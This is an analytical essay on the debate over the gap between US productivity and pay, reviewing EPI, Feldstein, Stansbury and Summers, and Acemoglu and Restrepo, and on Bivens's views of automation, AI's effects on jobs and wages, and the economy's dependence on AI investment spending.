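Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist who had advised Ronald Reagan, thought that most of the supposed gap between productivity and pay came from measurement mistakes. In *Did Wages Reflect Growth in Productivity?*, Feldstein (2008) objected to comparisons that leave out benefits, which had grown from about a tenth of compensation in 1970 to almost a fifth in 2006. He also objected to adjusting productivity and pay for inflation with different price indexes. He used output prices for both, because an employer decides what it can afford to pay based on the price of its own product. Average compensation then grew 1.7 percent a year from 1970 to 2006, close to productivity growth of 1.9 percent. With consumer prices, compensation grew only 1.2 percent a year.

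EPI's figures already included benefits. The price objection applied to the 2015 calculation, in which different price indexes accounted for 30 percent of the gap since 1973, but not to the 43-point gap, because Mishel and Bivens adjusted both series with consumer prices. The remaining disagreement is about whose pay to measure. Feldstein's average includes executives, so it can keep up with productivity while the median falls behind.

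Robert Lawrence reached a result similar to Feldstein's in *Does Productivity Still Determine Worker Compensation?* (2016), which examined average pay in the United States and other countries. According to Dean Baker, an economist at the progressive Center for Economic and Policy Research, Lawrence found that average American pay had kept pace with net productivity until the Great Recession. Baker agreed with the finding but did not consider it new, because he saw wage stagnation as mostly a transfer from factory workers and retail clerks to doctors, bankers and chief executives. EPI's own figures support Baker's view for the years before 2000.

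Another objection, which the conservative think tank American Compass attributes to Scott Winship, is that one group's pay should not be measured against the output of the whole economy. If highly paid workers became much more productive and others did not, a competitive market would produce the same gap between typical pay and overall productivity without any increase in employer power. Mishel replied in the Economic Policy Institute's *Connecting the dots on the divergence between pay and productivity* that this would mean the typical worker was only 9 percent more productive than in 1979, despite more education, more experience and better equipment. He also pointed out that typical pay had kept pace with overall productivity for 25 years after the war.

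Mishel's reply makes the critics' view look unlikely but does not refute it. Economists can measure output per hour for the whole economy, but they have no comparable figure for the median worker. The gap between productivity and pay therefore shows how unequally income grew, and the case that employer power contributed to it has to rest on evidence about the separate causes.

### Whether faster productivity growth still raises pay

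Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, accepted EPI's data on the gap between productivity and pay and asked what would happen to pay if productivity grew faster. They published their first results in 2017 and updated them with Jacob Greenspon in *Productivity and Pay in the United States and Canada* (2021), which compares pay to water in a bucket and productivity growth to water from a hose. If the bucket isn't filling because the hose leaks, turning up the tap may do nothing, but if the bucket has a hole, turning up the tap still helps.

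They tested this with a regression, which estimates how two things move together while holding others constant:

growth of pay = constant + b × growth of productivity + effect of unemployment

A value of 1 for b means that productivity growth passes fully into pay, and 0 means that none of it does. Using three-year averages for the United States, they found values of 0.5 to 0.7 for median compensation and 0.3 to 0.9 for production and nonsupervisory workers, who hold about 80 percent of private-sector jobs. They concluded that productivity growth mostly does pass into pay and that something unrelated to it has been pushing pay down.

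The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) responded to the 2017 version in *New paper on pay-productivity link does not overturn EPI findings*. Stansbury and Summers had estimated b at 0.6 for production workers, both before and after the mid-1970s. When EPI added the level of unemployment to the regression, alongside the change in unemployment, the estimate for the later period fell to 0.5. Without the late 1990s, it was 0.3, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This last test is not very informative, because it removes the one recent period when productivity and pay both accelerated.

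The constant in EPI's regression, which is the pay growth that neither productivity nor unemployment explains, is more useful. It fell from 2.5 percent a year before the mid-1970s to about zero afterward. Weaker unions and a lower minimum wage could account for that drop, but so could anything else that changed at the time.

Bivens wrote in The Hill's *Attacks on worker wages have kept benefits from middle class* (2017) that the findings were consistent with his own, since he had always considered productivity growth "necessary, but not sufficient" for higher pay. He is right that the two results are compatible. The regression also supports his view in one respect, because b should have been close to zero if new technology had both raised productivity and held down typical pay. Stansbury and Summers also argued in 2020 that workers' loss of power explains much of the slow growth in wages.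 The remaining disagreement was about the future. Bivens thought Summers might be treating wage suppression as a single episode that had ended, while he expected employers to find new ways to hold down pay unless policy stopped them.

In its 2017 response, the Economic Policy Institute (EPI) predicted that pay and productivity would move much closer together if unemployment averaged less than 5 percent, union coverage grew and minimum wages rose substantially. Unemployment was below 5 percent in most of the following years, but unions did not recover and Congress did not raise the federal minimum wage, so the forecast can be only partly checked. The data series in EPI's *The widening productivity-pay gap* shows that productivity rose 17 percent between the end of 2017 and the third quarter of 2026, while the pay of production and nonsupervisory workers rose 9 percent. Pay grew about half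 as fast as productivity over that period, compared with a third as fast between 1979 and 2017. Measured from the end of 2019, it grew about 42 percent as fast.

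## Evidence on whether automation and AI threaten jobs and pay

Technology is the main alternative to employer power as an explanation for slow pay growth. Bivens has argued against that explanation for years, first about industrial robots and then about AI. He thinks technology mostly determines how fast the economy grows, while policy and bargaining power determine who gets the money.

### Robots and local job losses

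In 2017 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated how industrial robots affected American employment and wages between 1990 and 2007. They compared commuting zones (clusters of counties that share a labor market) and found that jobs and wages did worse where local industries used more robots. The New York Times took this as evidence that automation threatened blue-collar workers more than trade did. Mishel and Bivens disagreed in the Economic Policy Institute's *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (2017).

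Comparing places does not show how many jobs the whole country lost. Suppose a car plant installs robots and lays off 100 people. Cars become cheaper, so buyers in other states have more to spend on other things, and a factory elsewhere hires people to build the robots. The new jobs are outside the plant's commuting zone, so a local comparison doesn't count them as an effect of the robots. They even increase the estimated job loss, because the comparison measures how far the plant's area has fallen behind areas that gained jobs.

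Acemoglu and Restrepo recognized this problem and used a model of trade between commuting zones to estimate a national loss of 360,000 to 670,000 jobs. Mishel and Bivens considered the local estimates sound but not the model, which assumes perfectly competitive labor markets and full employment in both 1990 and 2007, so that changes in aggregate demand cannot affect employment. They acknowledged that a more realistic model could also produce larger losses, because robots may shift income to wealthy owners, who spend less of it.

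Mishel and Bivens also argued that the losses were small even if the model was right. The highest estimate, 670,000 jobs over 17 years, is about 40,000 a year, or about 2 percent of yearly net job growth in the mid-2010s. Acemoglu and Restrepo themselves estimated that trade with China had eliminated three times as many jobs as robots had. Chinese imports grew fastest late in the period, so Mishel and Bivens calculated that the imports' yearly effect from 1999 to 2007 was about four times that of robots.

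Bivens was less strict about local evidence when it supported his own estimates. Two months after the robot report, he used differences between local areas to support his figure for national wage losses from trade. If cheaper cars create jobs in other places, cheaper imported clothes do too, so local comparisons have the same limitation in both cases.

Robots are only a small part of automation, so Mishel and Bivens looked at broader measures too. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's local data, other investment in information technology had a neutral or positive effect on employment. The national figures from the Economic Policy Institute also fit poorly with the idea that automation caused wage stagnation:

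| Period | Productivity growth per year | Growth in software investment per year | Typical workers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1995 | 1.5% | 16.4% | Stagnant |
| 1995–2002 | 3.3% | 16.3% | Strongest growth in a generation |
| 2002–2007 | 2.2% | 6.5% | Stagnant |
| 2007–2016 | 1.3% | 4.2% | Stagnant |

Jobs also moved between occupations about half as fast after 2000 as they had between 1940 and 1980. This is good evidence against a surge of automation in the 2000s, but weaker evidence that automation did no harm. Bivens credits the wage growth of the late 1990s to very low unemployment, which could have hidden some damage from automation.

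### Automation and wage inequality

The best-known theory linking technology to inequality, skill-biased technological change, holds that new technology widens pay gaps by raising demand for college-educated workers relative to others. In their 2021 analysis for the Economic Policy Institute, Mishel and Bivens relied mainly on work by economists who had developed this theory when they assigned automation an effect of zero after 1995.

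David Autor, Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found that the wage return to a year of college rose from about 7.6 percent in 1980 to 12.6 percent in 2000, but only to 14.1 percent by 2017. Yet the gap between high earners and the median grew faster after 2000 than before. A related theory is that computers eliminate routine, middle-wage jobs while the number of jobs at the top and bottom grows. Autor's own data did not show this pattern after 1999.

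Mishel and Bivens reported that relative demand for graduates grew 46 percent more slowly from 1999 to 2017 than in the previous two decades. That is still more than half the earlier rate, so this evidence does not show that growth stopped.

Acemoglu and Restrepo came to the opposite conclusion in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Econometrica, 2022). They attributed 50 to 70 percent of the change in the American wage structure since 1980 to automation, and concluded that rising market power and the decline of unions had not played a major role. In their theory, machines take over particular tasks and lower the pay of the groups who used to do them. This can happen even if the machines are only slightly cheaper than the workers and add little to productivity.

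Most of the evidence Mishel and Bivens assembled against skill-biased technological change does not count against this theory. Slow productivity growth is compatible with it, and so is a flat college wage premium if automation also replaces some graduates. But Acemoglu and Restrepo explained pay differences between groups of workers defined by traits such as education, age and sex. Much of the pay-productivity gap comes from the very highest earners and from profits, which a comparison of group averages largely misses. Automation could therefore explain much of the inequality between groups but less of the gap that Bivens studies, though it probably explains some of it.

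### The 2024 report on AI

In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), Bivens and Ben Zipperer, a senior economist at EPI, applied the same reasoning to AI. They traced the dispute over inequality to two models of the labor market.

In the competitive model, supply and demand allow only one combination of pay and employment. If graduates' pay rises while their numbers grow, an economist using this model must conclude that demand for them has increased. New technology is the obvious explanation, though often nobody has measured its effect directly.

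Bivens and Zipperer preferred a model in which changing jobs is costly. A worker who leaves may need a new commute, new child care and new health insurance, so an employer can pay somewhat less than its competitors without losing all its workers. The same level of employment is then possible at a range of wages, and unions and minimum wages affect where pay ends up in that range. This would explain why many studies find that higher minimum wages do not reduce employment. Policy can cause inequality in this model, but the model doesn't rule out technology as another cause.

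On unemployment, they compared an economy short of aggregate demand to a hotel that has staff for 50 parties but only 45 bookings. Technology could cause such a shortfall by raising potential output quickly, but in practice demand changes much more than potential output does. As the economy entered the five recessions before the pandemic, growth in actual output fell by an average of 4.6 percentage points, while growth in potential output slowed by 0.4.

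They also found that average unemployment since the Second World War had been lower in business cycles with faster productivity growth. This comparison has only about a dozen data points, and the causation may run the other way. Bivens had argued in 2017 that low unemployment raises productivity because employers invest more in saving labor when workers are scarce.

Their most direct evidence on job losses came from Autor and Anna Salomons, who estimated in 2018 what happens when productivity rises by 1 percent in one sector. By Bivens and Zipperer's rough reading of the results:

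- Employment in the sector itself falls by about 0.1 percent.
- The extra income creates almost as many jobs when people spend it elsewhere.
- Industries that buy the sector's cheaper products add almost twice as many jobs as the sector loses.

Total employment therefore rises by a little under 0.2 percent. Autor and Salomons also found that labor's share of income fell in the sectors that automated and that other sectors did not offset the fall. This result is less reassuring about pay, and Bivens and Zipperer left it out.

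### The trucking "black box"

Trucking companies first installed electronic recorders, or black boxes, to check that long-haul drivers took the rest that safety rules require. Employers now value the recorders because they can use them to avoid paying for time when the truck isn't moving cargo. Bivens and Zipperer pointed out that the same device could prove how long a driver had waited at a port. During the supply-chain backlog of 2021 and 2022, drivers sometimes waited for days without pay. Bivens and Zipperer thought employers could refuse to pay because deregulation and the decline of the Teamsters had left drivers with little power. They guessed that the much stronger union of the 1950s would have rejected the black box.

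The example supports a more modest conclusion than the one Bivens and Zipperer drew. In one of the models they cited, an employer can get more effort from workers by paying them well, so that they fear losing the job, or by watching them closely. Cheaper monitoring encourages employers to watch workers more closely instead, which can lower wages. Whether an employer can do this depends on power, but the option would not exist without the monitoring technology. Bivens and Zipperer added that this kind of technology may even reduce productivity, because people spend more hours supervising others. Weak productivity growth therefore does not rule out harm to pay.

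### Remedies

Bivens and Zipperer saw little use for labor policies designed specifically for AI. Their example was hiring software that automatically rejected people who had been out of work for more than six months, a practice some reformers wanted to ban in the mid-2010s. They argued that a ban would have helped some applicants at the expense of others, because there were too few jobs for everyone. More spending in the economy would have created jobs for both groups.

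They recommended three broad policies: easier union organizing, stronger social insurance and sustained low unemployment. Losing a job does less damage if health insurance doesn't depend on it, unemployment benefits are generous and another good job is available. Unions can negotiate rules for particular workplaces. Hollywood writers, for instance, won a contract that lets them use AI but prevents studios from using it to deny them credit.

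The Economic Policy Institute's *Federal AI legislation* (2024) later built on the report by Bivens and Zipperer but also called for more targeted measures, including removing AI-specific barriers to workers' voice and strengthening employment protections. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) favors targeted policies that governments can adapt, because AI's effects will be uneven. Bivens's broader approach has the advantage of not requiring governments to predict which occupations AI will affect. It offers less to someone whose specific skills lose their value, since a new job at much lower pay is still a large loss.

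### Dependence on AI spending

Bivens's more immediate concern is that the AI investment boom will end. His briefing *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, written after the growth figures for the end of 2025 came out, estimates how much the boom was adding to growth.

AI investment raises demand directly, through data centers, equipment, software and research. These categories added about 0.76 percentage points to growth in the first half of 2025, compared with 0.4 points in a typical year between 2007 and 2019, and Bivens attributed the extra 0.35 points to AI. The AI boom also raises share prices, which leads shareholders to spend more. Households owned about $40 trillion in stocks. He calculated that if prices fell by a quarter, to a more normal multiple of earnings, households would lose $10 trillion and cut spending by about 2 cents for each dollar lost, a total of $200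 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP.

Together the two effects total about 1 percentage point, and the economy grew 2.2 percent in 2025. This is consistent with the claim, in notes from a May 2026 webinar by the Economic Policy Institute (2026), that AI-related spending accounted for about half of 2025 growth. But the estimate is high, and Bivens said he had rounded up aggressively. The stock figure measures what a future crash would cost the economy, not what rising prices added in 2025. Bivens also noted in his slides, *Too Many Thoughts on AI-Driven Spending and the U.S. Macroeconomy*, that AI-related companies produced only 50 to 60 percent of the stock market's gains since 2022. Imports supply much of the equipment, perhaps a third or more, and do not count toward American output. Correcting for imports and for the AI share of stock gains lowers the total to about 0.6 or 0.7 points, or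 roughly 30 percent of 2025 growth.

In the briefing, Bivens doubted that AI spending alone was keeping the country out of a recession. He has since become more worried. In *A hot economy for billionaires, but not for everyone else*, which the Economic Policy Institute published on November 17, 2026, he called AI spending the economy's only real source of strength. He added that it had done little for the wider labor market, where wage growth had been slowing for a year.

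If the boom collapses, Bivens would respond as in any other recession, with lower interest rates and more money for unemployment benefits, food assistance and families with children. This may be harder than it was in 2021. Krugman (2026), in *The Crisis Next Time*, warned that a collapse could lead to a liquidity trap, in which interest rates are already too low for further cuts to revive spending. He also pointed to persistently high inflation, which stimulus could make worse. Bivens and Zipperer consider government spending and taxes more powerful than interest rates, so their strategy could still work in a liquidity trap, but it would depend on Congress.

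### The May 2026 webinar

Bivens and Zipperer discussed AI policy at the webinar with Samantha Sanders, who directs EPI's government and advocacy work. The notes are a joint summary and do not attribute views to individual speakers. They describe the panel's level of alarm about AI and jobs as "pretty low – until proven otherwise." The panel thought some companies were "AI-washing," or blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes.

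The panel's most surprising proposal was a "token tax" to slow the use of AI. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process, which developers usually charge for. The tax fits awkwardly with the 2024 report, which argued that AI could raise living standards and that AI-specific policies would do little. It would raise the cost of both helpful and harmful uses. The panel also suggested requiring data centers to make a net positive contribution to their local areas, for example to the power grid.

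### Productivity forecasts and the data so far

In 2024 Bivens and Zipperer wrote that the most optimistic forecasts expected AI to raise annual productivity growth by about 1 percentage point. The figure came from Goldman Sachs, which expected a gain of 1.5 points but thought AI would partly replace other technologies. Adding 1 point to the 2007 to 2019 average of 1.5 percent would bring productivity growth to 2.5 percent. The United States sustained that rate for decades after World War II, with lower unemployment than in recent decades.

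In his later briefing, Bivens used the full 1.5 points as the high estimate and Acemoglu's forecast of 0.15 points as the low one. He argued that even the high estimate was no larger than the acceleration of the late 1990s, when workers did well. But Acemoglu's low forecast doesn't necessarily mean that few workers will be replaced, because in his theory automation can replace workers without raising productivity much.

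AI has become far more capable since these forecasts, and productivity growth has picked up. Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it at about 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade, according to Slashdot's *Where's The Evidence That AI Increases Productivity?*. The 1.3-point increase exceeds the 2024 report's most optimistic forecast, but one year is weak evidence about a decade, and AI may not be the cause. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* attributes the gains mostly to companies shedding workers they had kept on during the pandemic.

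### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI is already replacing people, the effect should appear first in occupations whose tasks it can do. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, found that unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. A Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to government records. It found no effect on earnings or hours, according to Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*.

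The evidence on young workers is less reassuring. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found in payroll records that employment had declined for young workers in occupations exposed to AI but barely changed for older workers in them. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* compares this study with others that reach different conclusions. One found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but the decline began in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in November of that year.

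The unemployment figures are also a poor way to detect harm to new graduates. Government statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so someone who has never had a job is in neither the exposed nor the unexposed group. The payroll records can show a fall in hiring but not whether AI caused it.

Bivens attributes the weak market for young graduates mostly to a general slowdown, since unemployment rose for other workers too. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) gives this view some support, linking a youth unemployment crisis to a slowdown that also reduced seasonal hiring of teenagers in sectors AI has hardly touched. The slowdown and AI could both be contributing. According to Beech's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026), federal data can't yet show conclusively whether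 AI is changing the labor market. The studies so far support Bivens's view that AI has not caused mass unemployment, but they are a weak basis for predicting the next few years.

### If AI can also do the new jobs

Bivens's case for managing automation through aggregate demand assumes that people will do the work that extra demand creates. Higher productivity raises incomes, people spend the money, and businesses hire to meet the demand. If people don't spend enough, the government can make up the difference. Earlier machines left plenty of tasks that only people could do, so the historical evidence he relies on comes from economies where this assumption held.

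Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether it will continue to hold. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil describes an optimistic camp that expects AI to create demand for human-centered work and an alarmed camp that expects AI to take over whole sets of tasks from start to finish. If the alarmed camp is right, extra spending would raise output and sales of computing power without creating many jobs.

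Some people would still have work because computing capacity is limited, many patients and parents want a human nurse or teacher, and governments can hire people directly. But employers would have little reason to pay a person much more than the cost of an AI system that does the same job. Demand policy could then meet its goal of low unemployment while wages fell.

Unions would also have less leverage, because a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. A credible threat to automate would hold down wages, as a threat to move production abroad does. A union contract can restrict AI at one company but not at a new competitor with hardly any employees.

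The webinar panel considered what to do if AI caused unprecedented job losses. According to the Economic Policy Institute, the owners of AI and of the businesses it makes more productive would then gain while everyone else lost, and "ownership has to be redistributed." Redistributing ownership goes well beyond the 2024 remedies, which were meant to raise pay and make losing a job less costly. Owning part of AI companies would give people an income even if no employer needed them.
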